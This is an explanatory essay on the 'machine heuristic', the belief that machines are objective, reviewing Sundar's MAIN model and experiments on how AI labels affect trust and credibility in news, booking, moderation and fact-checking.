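# The machine heuristic and the belief that machines are objective

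## What is the machine heuristic, and where did the idea come from?

The machine heuristic is a mental shortcut by which people assume that information or a decision from a machine is objective and accurate, without examining it closely. S. Shyam Sundar, a communication scholar at Pennsylvania State University, named it in *The MAIN Model* (2008), a book chapter on how young people judge what they find online. Researchers have since applied the idea to travel-booking agents, content moderation and automated fact-checking.

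Suppose two readers see the same news stories in the same order. One reads a note saying that an editor picked the stories, and the other reads that a computer did. If the second reader thinks better of the stories because they believe a computer has no politics or favourites, that reader is using the machine heuristic. They are applying a general rule about machines rather than judging the stories themselves, and the note was enough to bring that rule to mind.

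Strictly speaking, the machine heuristic is only the general belief that machines are objective, used as a rule of judgement. It is easily confused with trusting this particular news program, or with acting on what the program puts out, say by reading only the stories at the top. A reader can hold the general belief and still distrust a given program, perhaps because it has made bad recommendations before. People also sometimes follow a program they distrust because checking it would take too long.

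### Cues and rules of thumb

Sundar based the idea on work in social psychology, mainly Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, which distinguishes two ways of judging a message. In systematic processing, people weigh the content in detail. In heuristic processing, they rely on a simple rule they already have in memory, such as "experts can be trusted".

An early experiment shows the difference. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had people read a persuasive message containing either six arguments or two, from a likable or an unlikable communicator. Some readers expected to discuss the topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to care about it, while the rest expected to discuss something else. Readers who expected to discuss the topic were persuaded more by six arguments than by two, and the communicator's likability made no difference.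 The other readers were persuaded more by the likable communicator, regardless of the number of arguments.

Likability in this experiment is a cue, something a person notices that can bring a heuristic, or rule, to mind. A cue has no effect on people who lack the rule or do not believe it. For example, a long message looks strong at a glance only to someone who believes that length implies strength. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) add that heuristics vary in their perceived reliability, meaning how far a person considers the rule a valid guide in a given situation. So two people can read the same "chosen by a computer" note and both know the saying that computers are neutral, but only one of them may trust that saying.

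When does a heuristic come into play? Sundar, following later work by Serena Chen and Chaiken, gives three conditions:

- The cue has to be available at the moment of judgement. The reader of the news list must notice the note.
- The rule has to be accessible in memory. Rules that people use often come to mind more easily.
- The rule has to apply to the situation. Freedom from bias matters a good deal in choosing political news, and rather less in choosing a love poem.

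These conditions affect how to interpret the experiments. If a label makes no difference to people's ratings, they may not think machines are objective, but they may equally have missed the label or seen no connection between objectivity and the task.

Sundar argues that people can use heuristics in careful thinking as well as in quick judgments. His example is a web page on safe sex endorsed by the American Medical Association. One visitor sees the name and immediately accepts the advice. Another reasons that if such experts are bothering to recommend these practices, casual sex must be quite common. Both use the expertise heuristic, but the second visitor uses it as a premise in a longer chain of thought. The machine heuristic could work the same way, so evidence that people thought hard about a machine's output would not rule out the heuristic. Sundar also thinks that people usually apply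 such rules without knowing it and can then report only that a message feels credible. Researchers can ask people about the rules they use consciously, but he concedes that the automatic ones may be harder to draw out.

### The MAIN model

The 2008 chapter starts from the problem that people traditionally judged information by its source, but online the source is often unclear. For example, a friend might email an item from a newsgroup, where someone had posted it from a newspaper's website, which had taken it from a wire report. Hardly anyone can assess every layer. Sundar argued that users rely on cues instead, and that the technology itself supplies many of them, in addition to any in the content.

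MAIN stands for the four features of digital media that do this. Modality is the form of the content, such as text, sound or video. Agency is who or what appears to be the source. Interactivity is the capacity to respond to what the user does, and navigability is how a site or device lets people move around in it. Sundar calls these features affordances, meaning capabilities that suggest a possible action to the user, as a mouse suggests pointing and clicking.

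In the model, an affordance conveys a cue, the cue triggers a heuristic, and the heuristic produces a judgement about some quality of the content. That judgement affects credibility, which is how believable people find the source or message, whether or not it is true. In Sundar's example, an online shop signals that it is interactive by inviting visitors to chat live with a customer-service agent. The invitation brings to mind a rule about service. The visitor infers that good service means good information, and finds the site credible.

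The machine heuristic falls under agency, and the news list follows the same steps. The reader sees on the site that a computer selected the stories, applies the rule that machines have no ideological bias, judges the selection objective, and finds the stories more credible. Sundar's own example is a news aggregator such as Google News, which advertises that an algorithm chooses its stories. He expects the machine heuristic to be the overarching one there. Smaller cues on the page, such as a story's age and outlet, trigger further heuristics that operate within it, and their effects may differ from those on a page that a human editor compiled.

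Agency also covers other heuristics, including the bandwagon heuristic (if others think this is good, so should I) and the authority heuristic. Meinert and Krämer (2022), in *How the expertise heuristic accelerates decision-making and credibility judgments in social media*, count 29 heuristics in the whole model. A single affordance can trigger several of them, some favourable to credibility and some not. That is realistic, but with so many heuristics that can have opposite effects, it is not hard to find one that fits a result after the fact.

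Meinert and Krämer also object that focus groups and questionnaires depend on what people can and will report about their own thinking, while experiments that change a cue and record the resulting judgement don't show what happened in between. To study that process, they timed 185 people as they chose between sources, because a real shortcut should save effort. An expertise cue made people faster, but it did not make them ignore everything else, which a strict one-cue rule would require. Their study tested the expertise heuristic, but the experiment that gave rise to the machine heuristic also doesn't show what happens between cue and judgement.

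### The news experiment of 2001

Sundar and Nass (2001), in *Conceptualizing sources in online news*, had 48 people read the same six news stories through an online service. The only difference was who the researchers said had selected the stories: news editors, the computer terminal the participants were sitting at, other users of the service, or the participants themselves, who went through a sham selection task. Each person got one of these accounts, so an even split would put about twelve people in each group. After each story, participants filled in a paper questionnaire about how they saw it.

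Participants rated the stories higher in quality when they thought the computer had chosen them than when they thought news editors had. But other users were the overall favourite. Participants liked the stories more, and thought them better, when other users had supposedly picked them than when editors or the participants themselves had.

The 2001 experiment was meant to support a typology of online sources by showing that readers respond differently to different kinds. It did not test the machine heuristic, which did not yet have a name. Seven years later, Sundar wrote that readers preferred the computer to the editors "probably because of the operation of the machine heuristic". The "probably" is needed because the questionnaires asked how people perceived the stories, and a high rating for a story does not show whether the reader thinks machines are objective.

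One rival explanation, which requires no belief about machines, is that participants simply thought poorly of news editors. That would explain the computer's advantage over editors and also the other users' advantage, which Sundar attributes to the bandwagon heuristic. He may be right that two separate shortcuts were at work, but a single low opinion of editors could have produced the same results. And although the differences among the four sources were statistically significant, a dozen or so people per group is a weak basis for a general claim about how humans see machines. It is better to treat the 2001 result as the observation that prompted the hypothesis, and to look to other studies for tests of it.

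### When the machine looks human

In the 2008 chapter, Sundar also predicted that people would credit an interface that looks like a machine with objectivity and other mechanical traits. A humanlike look would weaken the machine heuristic, so people would assume the interface was less objective. A humanlike voice, manner of speaking or personality would instead cue social presence, the sense of communicating with a social being.

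He suggested that the two heuristics "may toggle", with the content determining which one helps credibility. Seeming like a machine is an advantage when picking news, but seeming like a person might be better for emotional matters. His example was Ramona, a chatbot of the time that was very good at getting strangers to trust it and tell it about themselves.

An older research tradition, in which Nass was a leading figure, holds that people respond to computers socially, much as they respond to other people. In the interview *對話世界頂尖學者* (2025) (roughly, "dialogues with the world's top scholars"), the communication scholar Eun-Ju Lee says that this view and the machine heuristic contradict each other. Heuristics have the most influence when people are putting in little effort, so the machine heuristic should widen the difference between responses to humans and to machines when people are inattentive.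 On the older view, that is when people treat the computer as a person. Sundar's toggle offers a way to keep both ideas, provided researchers can predict which cue people will follow, which is hard for a chatbot that identifies itself as an AI and then chats like a friend.

### A definition that moved

Researchers have changed their definition of the machine heuristic over the years. In 2008 it was the belief that a machine is objective in its selection and free from ideological bias. Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, a study of airline bookings, defined it as the rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. The worry in that study was about handing over a credit card number and had little to do with ideology. In Penn State's account of the study, Sundar suggested that people may think machines don't gossip or have unlawful designs on their data. He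 also pointed out that the people who build and run the machines could exploit this trust. Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, developed a questionnaire scale for the concept, and by then its core was an assumption of superior performance.

These are different beliefs. A program that ranks news without any political leaning may still rank it badly, and an accurate program may leak everything its users type. A person could reasonably accept one claim and reject the others, so two studies of "the machine heuristic" may be about different beliefs. Also, if the heuristic is by definition the belief that machines are more trustworthy, as in the 2019 wording, then finding that it goes along with trust in a machine is less informative than it sounds.

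Yang and Sundar also identified six sets of words that people associate with machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. "Fair" is close to the original idea of 2008, but "rigid" and "superfluous" are unflattering.

### The negative version

Researchers now treat negative beliefs about machines as a separate heuristic. Molina and Sundar (2024), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, distinguish a positive machine heuristic, that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, from a negative one, that machines cannot make nuanced subjective judgements. Both apply to content moderation, which their study examined. A machine will not penalise a post out of dislike for the author's party, but it may fail to recognise a joke. According to Penn State, experienced users of information technology tended to trust AI moderators less because they believed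 that machines miss the nuances of human language.

One person can hold both the favourable and the unfavourable rule about machines. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that trust in a fact-checker depended on how strongly its interface triggered each rule. In Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, Liao argues that the two views can cancel each other out, which might explain why studies that only ask whether people trust the human or the AI more get inconsistent results.

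That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute. The positive heuristic can explain why a machine label raises credibility, the negative one can explain why it lowers credibility, and a balance between them can explain why it has no effect. To be useful, the two-sided theory has to specify in advance which cues and tasks will trigger which heuristic, or researchers have to measure both beliefs directly. Liao and colleagues partly address this. They found that the negative heuristic was more likely to appear when the system based its verdict on evidence than in the study's other conditions, and people might think weighing evidence requires human judgement.

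### Cues and experience

In *Rise of Machine Agency*, Sundar (2020) placed the heuristic in a wider framework for studying how people deal with AI. The framework separates a technology's symbolic effects, which come from what its features suggest to people, from its enabling effects, which come from what those features let people do. Penn State's *Using cues and actions to help people get along with artificial intelligence* describes these as a cue route and an action route.

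The cue route is the one the 2008 chapter described. When a chatbot identifies itself as a machine, users apply their stereotypes about machines, which by this time include "cold and unyielding" as well as accurate and precise. The action route concerns the interaction itself. A smart speaker may win trust by working well with its owner, but one that keeps asking questions defeats the purpose of having it. Sundar also expects people to rely on past experience and their own theories about algorithms when an interface gives them no good cues.

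The distinction matters because a stereotype about machines and experience with a particular kind of machine can both lead people to trust it. In the Penn State account, Sundar gives the example of pilots who trust the autopilot so completely that they become less vigilant and are unprepared when something goes wrong. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid even when it is wrong or other evidence contradicts it, and he takes it as a sign of people's deep trust in machine performance. But pilots have also seen autopilots work on many flights, so they could expect the autopilot to keep working without holding any stereotype about machines in general.

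## Does believing that machines are objective make people trust them?

A pilot can trust an autopilot because it has worked before, so trust in a machine is not in itself evidence of the machine heuristic. The theory predicts that if a label brings to mind a rule that only some people hold, the label will affect those people more.

In an invented example, travellers book a flight through a chat agent labelled as either a machine or a human, and the agent asks for their credit card details. Half the travellers believe strongly that machines are safe to deal with and half don't. The table shows two possible sets of results, as the share of each group that hands over the details.

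| | Machine agent | Human agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario A, strong believers | 70% | 50% |
| Scenario A, weak believers | 50% | 50% |
| Scenario B, strong believers | 70% | 70% |
| Scenario B, weak believers | 50% | 50% |

In scenario A, the label makes a difference of 20 percentage points among strong believers and none among weak ones, so it has triggered the belief. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the label depends on the belief. Its size is the difference between the two effects, here 20 minus 0. In scenario B, the strong believers are also more forthcoming than the weak ones, but they are just as forthcoming with a human as with a machine. The label has not triggered the belief, and the strong believers may simply be trusting people.

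The figures for the machine agent are the same in both scenarios, so if a study showed everyone a machine and found that believers trusted it more, the result would fit either scenario. The average effect of the label can also be misleading. In scenario A it is 10 points, but it would be only 2 points if one traveller in ten were a strong believer. Most experiments would miss an effect that small, even though the heuristic was working exactly as theorized.

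Interactions are also hard to measure precisely. With 160 travellers, 40 in each of scenario A's four cells, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the differences by about 15 points either way, not much less than the 20 points the researchers are looking for.

### Credit cards and chat agents

The results of Sundar and Kim's 2019 airline study, *Machine heuristic*, resembled scenario A. They recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, each person used a human or machine chat agent to find and buy a plane ticket. After returning the flight information, the agent asked for credit card details, and participants reported whether they intended to give them. Participants also responded to five statements about interacting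 with machines, which measured how strongly they held the machine heuristic.

Participants were more willing to give their details to the machine than to the human. Strong believers were more willing than weak believers to give them to the machine, but the two groups did not differ in what they would give a human. This lack of difference counts against scenario B, in which believers are simply more trusting in general. Among participants who did not hold the belief, the type of agent made no difference.

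This is good evidence that a label can trigger a belief people already have. It is weaker evidence about objectivity, because the belief was that machines are secure and trustworthy. The study also recorded only what people said they would do, which is less risky for them than typing in a real number. And because the study measured people's beliefs rather than assigning them at random, the strong believers may have differed in other ways, such as having booked many flights online without trouble.

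Sundar warned that others could exploit this trust, for example through phishing, in which a criminal poses as a trustworthy source to obtain passwords or card numbers. He also advised honest developers to make clear that a system is a machine with no human involved, since that could increase trust, but a phishing site can do the same. According to Penn State, Sundar thinks people who trust machines highly need only subtle hints that they are dealing with one, so subtle hints may be enough to deceive the people most vulnerable to this kind of fraud.

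### What the questionnaires ask

The interaction test depends on an accurate measure of belief. Yang and Sundar set out to provide a standard one in their 2024 paper, also called *Machine heuristic*. They drew up questions from their definition of the concept and an open-ended survey of 270 people. They then gave the questions to 448 people and ran an exploratory factor analysis, which finds questions that people tend to answer alike. The same grouping held in a survey of a new sample of 411 people. The final scale has seven items.

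The seven items reflect the heuristic, so a person who holds the rule firmly should score high on all of them. The six sets of descriptive labels, such as "expert" and "rigid", are "formative" indicators, meaning that together they make up the concept, much as income and schooling make up social status. A person who scores high on one set need not score high on the others. For example, someone might think a hiring program expert and efficient but not at all fair, having read that such programs can copy the prejudices in old hiring records.

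So Yang and Sundar are measuring something wider than a belief in objectivity, since fairness is only one of six components. Their measure is reasonable for predicting who will favour machines in general. It is less helpful for testing the 2008 idea, because people could score high if they think machines are unbiased or if they just think machines perform well.

Some questionnaires meant to measure the machine heuristic also ask about trust itself. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* reports a measure of "machine heuristics" whose seven items include "I trust AI more than humans when discussing my beliefs." A correlation between this score and trust in a chatbot could arise simply because both measure trust.

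Waddell (2025), in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, stayed much closer to Sundar's original wording. He asked 820 Americans whether a news story written by an algorithm must be objective and whether it must be free of bias. Average agreement was 2.89 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the typical participant disagreed with the machine heuristic as Sundar first stated it. The word "must" sets a high bar, since a person can think algorithms are usually less biased than reporters without thinking they always are. Even so, the figure is strikingly low for a rule of thumb meant to explain how people in general react to machines. People who agreed more found the story more credible, but only by about a tenth of a point for each extra point of agreement.

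Waddell also points out that people can agree with a heuristic without using it. A reader may agree that algorithms are objective but never think of it while reading about the weather. Another may rely on the heuristic without noticing, then reject it when they see it stated in a questionnaire.

### Who holds the belief

In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, Molina and Sundar looked for traits that predict whether someone will apply the favourable or the unfavourable rule about machines. According to Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence*, they told 676 Americans that they were helping to test a content moderation system still in development. Participants read definitions of hate speech and suicidal ideation, then saw one of four social media posts, which the system had either flagged or left alone. They also learned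 whether an AI, a human or both together had made that decision. Afterwards, they answered a questionnaire about themselves.

People who distrusted other people tended to be more positive about machines, while heavy users of technology tended to be more negative. Conservatives were more likely to trust AI moderation. Fear of AI also helped predict which rule a person applied.

The finding about distrust suggests another way to read the airline study. The heuristic compares machines with people, so someone can accept it because they think highly of machines or because they think poorly of people. Sundar thinks distrustful users rely on the idea that machines are accurate, objective and free from ideology, but they might equally prefer anything to a human moderator. Asking people to rate machines without comparing them to humans would help to separate these explanations.

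The result for conservatives is harder to explain. Molina and Sundar suggest that it may come from distrust of mainstream media and social media companies. But those companies run the AI moderators, so we might expect people who distrust the companies to distrust their software too. The explanation works only if people see the software as independent of the company that runs it.

Other researchers have found a similar link between suspicion of people and openness to machines. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta, 2025) calls this "deferred trust", but its evidence comes from a homogeneous sample and static scenarios. In *AI Agency in Fact-Checking*, Lan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed 506 Beijing residents a conspiracy-theory article with a warning from either an AI or a human fact-checker. The more inclined participants were to believe in conspiracies, the more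 the AI label raised their opinion of the fact-checker's precision and objectivity. Participants with a higher opinion of the fact-checker also reported a stronger intention to correct friends who shared such stories.

Molina suggests that designers stress human involvement to users who think badly of machines, and the AI's accuracy to users who think well of them. Sundar says that people with too much faith in AI should hear about its limits. This advice conflicts with Molina's for users who believe strongly in machines, because telling them how accurate the system is would raise their trust, which may already be too high.

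### Fact-checkers and news bots

More recent experiments have moved from travel agents to sources of news and fact-checks, and they do not reproduce scenario A so neatly.

In a preregistered study, Liao and colleagues showed 291 American adults headlines in simulated social media posts, with a verdict from an AI or a human fact-checker. One group read that information elsewhere contradicted the post, another read that the post had suspicious wording or unusual phrasing, and a third got no explanation. Penn State reports that people trusted the AI and the humans about equally overall, but preferred the AI for scanning large numbers of posts for warning signs and the humans for piecing evidence together.

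Both rules of thumb about machines predicted trust, and verdicts based on evidence tended to bring the unfavourable one to mind. Participants understood these verdicts better than those based on wording, so a clearer explanation can still remind people of what they think machines do badly.

*Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI* (Zhang, Fang and Pan, 2026) reports a study in which 480 participants read corrections from a human, an AI or the two working together. The corrections dealt with health or social topics and relied on either facts or logic. Both the AI and the joint source evoked a stronger machine heuristic than the human did. Even so, AI fact-checking was associated with lower perceived quality and more negative attitudes, while collaboration raised perceived quality.

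A simple chain from label to belief to trust can't produce that result unless something else has the opposite effect. The AI label might raise quality ratings a little by suggesting objectivity but lower them more by suggesting that nobody checked the work. That would fit the better ratings for collaboration, where a human is involved. Zhang and colleagues also found that the AI label's effect on the heuristic varied with algorithm appreciation, a tendency to give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. This fits the theory, which holds that people's existing tendencies matter. However, they did not expect social topics to strengthen the heuristic, and that finding would also be surprising if people applied it only to dry, technical matters.

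Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) report the result closest to scenario B in *Normalizing AI*. They showed 233 people an accurate or inaccurate tweet on the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who endorsed the machine heuristic rated the source as more credible and saw more objectivity and accuracy and less bias. Whether the profile was human or AI had no significant effect on any of these ratings in the sample as a whole.

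Jung and colleagues call this the "evanishing effect", meaning that people recognise the label but it does not systematically change their evaluations. They argue that people increasingly apply the heuristic to human and machine sources alike. A single experiment can't show a trend, though, and a belief that has the same effect on ratings of human journalists may not be about machines. Some participants may rate everything generously, including the statements about AI.

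Their further analysis points back towards scenario A. When they divided participants by belief, ratings of the human and AI profiles differed only among strong believers. This analysis was post hoc, meaning that it was chosen after seeing the data, from many possible analyses. If the label had no effect on anyone, four independent tests, one per rating, at the usual 5% threshold would have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive. Overlap between ratings of similar qualities lowers that figure, but freedom to choose where to divide strong from weak believers raises it. Also, a significant difference in one group and a non-significant one in the other don't prove that the groups differ from each other. Showing that requires a direct test of the interaction between belief and label.

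I would not dismiss the pattern entirely, because the theory predicted one of this kind and the airline study had already found it.

 A preregistered repeat, with the belief measured in advance, would carry much more weight.

A label may have so little effect on average partly because people often don't notice it. When Waddell didn't tell participants beforehand who had written the story, no more than 53% could correctly say afterwards whether it was a human or an algorithm. With a five-second notice beforehand, about 98% could. Eun-Ju Lee gives another reason in *Minding the source*, her interview with Lin and Chang (2025). In her model, people apply the machine heuristic only when they are thinking about the source and something about it has gone against their expectations. Even someone who believes the heuristic would therefore not apply it to a bot that posts an ordinary tweet.

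People who trust machines more can also judge their output more harshly. Oh and Park (2022), in *Are You Aware of What You Are Watching?*, showed 89 South Koreans the same list of 14 videos, half of them inappropriate, and told some that an algorithm had chosen it and others that a human editor had. On average, participants liked the recommendations better when they were attributed to the algorithm. Within that group, however, people with more trust in machines liked the recommendations less, the reverse of what Oh and Park had predicted. They suggest that these people expected the algorithm to match their tastes and were disappointed because the list wasn't personalized.

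That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The sample was small, and people's answers to the three questions about machines were not very consistent with each other. One question was whether machines are more objective than humans, and another was whether they make better ethical decisions. Someone could easily say yes to the first and no to the second.

### When the question comes after the label

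The interaction test requires a measure of what people believed before they saw the label. In several newer studies, researchers instead use mediation analysis to test whether the label strengthens the heuristic and whether the heuristic in turn changes trust. For this analysis, they measure the heuristic after people have seen the label.

Lan and colleagues show both the appeal and the weakness of this method. They also varied whether their article named an AI or a human as its author. Naming an AI rather than a human raised credibility by 0.18 points through favourable beliefs and lowered it by 0.21 points through unfavourable ones, with no significant effect overall. This is what one would expect if the two rules cancel out, as Liao proposed.

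But the questions were about "the author of the news you just read", not about machines in general. Participants rated, for example, whether that author had machine-like accuracy or lacked human intuition. Saying that an AI author lacks human intuition may only show that a participant read the label. And a participant who calls the author accurate is already judging this particular source, which is close to the credibility that the belief about machines is meant to explain.

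A deeper problem is that these experiments can't show whether beliefs about machines cause trust. Because researchers assign the label at random, they can conclude that it caused any change in participants' answers about machines or in their trust. They can't conclude that the change in answers caused the change in trust, because the answers weren't assigned at random. A participant might enjoy an AI's article for its novelty, decide that it is trustworthy, and only then agree that machines are precise. Trust would then have produced the belief, and the correlation would look the same. A general enthusiasm for technology could also produce both.

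Waddell found that an AI byline did not significantly raise agreement with the heuristic. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it may seem, because a cue works by reminding people of a rule they already hold, which need not change whether they agree with it. A reader who has always thought algorithms objective will say so whichever byline they see.

If researchers ask people whether they believe machines are objective before the experiment, trust formed during the experiment can't change their answers. Enthusiasm for technology could still explain both the belief and the trust. The questions may also bring the heuristic to mind just before the experiment starts, so it would help to ask them a week or two earlier.

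Researchers could test whether believing that machines are objective makes people trust them by changing that belief. They could show a randomly chosen half of the participants good evidence that algorithms can inherit human prejudice, then see whether a machine label increases trust less in that half. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* reports related experiments in which participants watched humans and AI systems make choices and judged how confident each one was, while the researchers kept actual performance the same. A final experiment tested whether prior beliefs about an agent's ability affect these judgements. It concerned ability rather than objectivity, though, and people can change their minds about how often a machine is right without changing their minds about whether it is fair.

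## Why do AI labels often lower credibility, and does that refute the idea?

On average, people believe a news story slightly less when they are told that an AI wrote it. If people assume that machines are objective, they should believe it more. How far this result counts against the machine heuristic depends on what the experiments compare and on what the theory predicted before anyone ran them.

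### Same text, different byline

In Waddell's study, which used the standard design, participants read a story about the weather or the stock market under one of two bylines, "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter" or "Blake Campbell, reporter". The text was the same under both, so any difference in the ratings comes from the byline. This label effect reflects what people think of AI journalism as a category and can't show whether AI writes well.

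To compare the texts themselves, researchers give people either a human-written or a machine-written text with no byline. In another design, each text carries a truthful label. If readers prefer the AI text in that design, they may like the label, or the text may be better.

People can rate AI-written text above human-written text on some measures, yet rate text lower when it is labelled as AI. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people rated advice written by either a human or a language model, with a label naming one or the other. The model's advice scored 4.17 for cognitive empathy (understanding how someone feels), against 3.50 for the human advice. But advice labelled as human scored 3.91 for overall quality, against 3.60 for advice labelled as AI. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024) reports a similar pattern. Without labels,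 participants rated AI-written versions of headlines as more accurate than the human originals. They doubted headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or written by humans.

When a study compares an AI label with a human one, the gap in credibility could come from either label. A group that sees no label helps to separate their effects. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment in which a representative sample of UK adults saw an article, half of them with an AI label and the rest with no label. The AI label lowered perceived accuracy, which is a penalty for AI. In studies that compare only an AI byline with a human one, part of the gap may instead be a bonus for the human.

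### What the pooled results show

Graefe and Bohlken (2020), in *Automated Journalism*, combined 12 studies with 4,473 participants. The overall difference in credibility between human and automated news was a Cohen's d of 0.0, where d is the gap between two average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings.

That zero is misleading because it averages results from different study designs. When only the byline changed, people rated the source as more credible if they thought it was human (d = 0.5). When they read different texts without bylines, credibility didn't differ. When the texts differed and had truthful labels, people found the automated news more credible, perhaps because those articles were better. Graefe and Bohlken concluded that the byline results contradict the machine heuristic. They thought the results fitted two other heuristics from the MAIN model, that journalists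 are experts and that it feels better to be addressed by a person.

The direction of these effects is easier to believe than their size. Graefe and Bohlken report that the byline alone had an effect size (d) of 1.8 on readability. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 96% of the people who saw a human byline would have to rate the text above the average for those who saw an algorithm's. Waddell's participants, by contrast, gave the same story nearly equal ratings for how well it was written, 4.93 out of 7 under an algorithm's byline and 4.87 under a human's.

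Later meta-analyses found a smaller penalty. Wang and Huang (2024), in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, reviewed 30 experiments and found a small negative effect on credibility but no overall effect on how people evaluated the news itself. Kim, Lee and Park (2026) pooled 41 effect sizes from 31 studies and found that AI labels carried a small but statistically significant penalty for both source and message credibility. The three reviews probably share many experiments, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

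Findings also differ on when the penalty is largest. Kim and colleagues found that an AI byline lowered credibility more when a human had written the article. This may be because AI-written articles sound like AI whatever the byline, so a human byline helps them less. But Wang and Huang found that a machine byline hurt news evaluations more when a machine had written the article. Both findings could be right, since credibility and news evaluations are different outcomes, but the explanation for Kim and colleagues' result would not account for Wang and Huang's.

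*When news is “written by artificial intelligence”* (2026), a systematic review of 47 studies, reports no uniform AI penalty. Of the 28 studies with a usable result for credibility, most found no effect or one that depended on circumstances. This need not contradict the pooled results, because a small penalty would produce many such findings. The gap in Waddell's experiment was 0.20 points on a seven-point scale (a d of about 0.15), and an experiment with 100 people per byline would detect an effect of that size less than one time in five.

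### Credibility and persuasion

A lower credibility rating does not necessarily make a message less persuasive. Huang and Wang's *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (2023) pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants, covering virtual assistants and AI doctors as well as robot journalists. Overall, AI was as persuasive as humans. It was less effective at shaping people's intentions, but not their attitudes or behaviour.

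Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, found a similar average across seven studies with 17,422 participants. Language models and humans differed in persuasiveness by 0.02 on a scale much like Cohen's d. However, the studies compared what models and people wrote or said, not the effect of labels. Their results also varied a great deal, so the near-zero average may hide situations in which either models or people are clearly more persuasive.

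*Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey experiment with over 1,500 Americans that tested labels more directly. Messages about public policy shifted people's views by almost 10 points, and they were equally persuasive whether labeled as coming from AI or from a human expert, even though most participants believed the labels. Readers can evidently think less of AI as a source and still be persuaded by its argument, because they can judge the argument themselves.

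### Less biased but less trusted

The experiment in *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025) used political news with either a human or a news bot as its author. Participants trusted the human journalists more and had more positive attitudes towards them, but thought the AI journalists were less biased.

This is a problem for anyone who equates objectivity with trust. In Sundar's 2008 account, a machine cue leads people to think a story is objective, and they therefore find it more credible. Here, people thought the story was objective, but that wasn't enough to win their trust. Their reaction isn't irrational, because readers also want a reporter to understand the story and answer for mistakes.

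In Waddell's data, readers who rated a story one point less biased rated it 0.43 points more credible on average. The AI byline lowered credibility by 0.27 points, apart from any effect through perceived bias or agreement with the heuristic. To offset that, the byline would have had to reduce perceived bias by about 0.6 points. The reduction he observed was about 0.1 points and not statistically significant. These are correlations, so the calculation is only illustrative, but it shows that an AI byline could make a story seem fairer and still leave it less credible.

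The clearest loss in Waddell's experiment was in authenticity. Among people told beforehand who wrote the story, the story scored 5.19 for authenticity with a human author and 4.40 with an algorithm. Trustworthiness fell from 5.10 to 4.57. The byline had no significant effect on the other nine individual ratings, and Waddell allows that these two results might be flukes. That is quite possible for trustworthiness, but the authenticity result is harder to dismiss because it stays significant even under a strict correction for testing eleven ratings.

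AI labels may lower credibility because people take "AI-generated" to mean that no human was involved, rather than because they suspect bias. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* attributes the doubts it found to this assumption. That explanation fits a finding in Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* that people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced". Someone could believe that machines have no political bias and still want an editor to check the facts.

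Readers may also look harder for faults once they think a computer wrote an article, because they may start searching for signs that it did. The European Journalism Observatory suggests this in its account of an early experiment, in which people found articles more readable when they believed a human had written them, even if an algorithm had. Neither explanation depends on whether readers believe machines are objective.

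### Can any result count against the theory?

Researchers can explain these findings by adding the negative machine heuristic, but the two heuristics together can then explain a rise in credibility, a fall or no change. *Effects of Human-GenAI Collaboration in News Production* (2026), a conference paper, reports that the two can offset each other. That may well happen, but the theory still doesn't predict which result a study will find.

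Defenders can reply that the theory's prediction can be worked out in advance from the task and the reader's beliefs. To test this, independent judges could first rate how much human judgement various kinds of story need, and readers could answer questions about machines a week before the experiment. Readers who think machines are accurate, and don't think they're rigid, should then find a list of share prices more credible with an AI byline. If they consistently found it less credible, the theory would be wrong.

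Predictions about how a news topic changes the effect of an AI byline have not held up well. Freedom from bias matters most in political news, so the machine heuristic suggests that an AI byline should help most there. But Wang and Huang found that machine authorship hurt news evaluations more for socio-political topics than for environmental ones. Kim and colleagues compared topics that involved values to different degrees and found only a non-significant trend in the direction they expected.

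Waddell tested the point directly. Some participants read a plain report of temperatures or share prices. Others read the same report with commentary that presented the temperatures as evidence of climate change or credited the market's rise to President Biden's policies. Waddell had registered a prediction beforehand that the byline would matter more for the stories with commentary, but it did not, even among people with strong views on the issue.

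Liao and colleagues came closer to what the reply requires in their fact-checking study. Either higher or lower average trust in the AI would have fit one version of the heuristic. But they also predicted that the favourable version would apply to spotting signs of fake news and the unfavourable one to weighing evidence, which could have turned out to be wrong.

Predictions based on people's beliefs have a better record, mainly because of the airline study, in which only believers preferred the machine. Jung and colleagues found a similar pattern, but only in an analysis they chose after seeing the data. However, *Equally Credible?* (Ptaszek and Metzger, 2026) found that people's existing attitudes to AI did not affect how credible they found AI-labelled and human-labelled information. This evidence is only indirect, because a general attitude to AI is not the same as a belief that machines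 are objective.

The objection therefore applies to much of the research, which uses the two heuristics to explain results after the fact, but it doesn't show that the theory is untestable. The drop in credibility caused by AI labels does refute the simplest version of the theory, that an AI byline makes readers in general find news more credible. Some people may still hold the favourable rule and use it, as the airline customers seem to have done.

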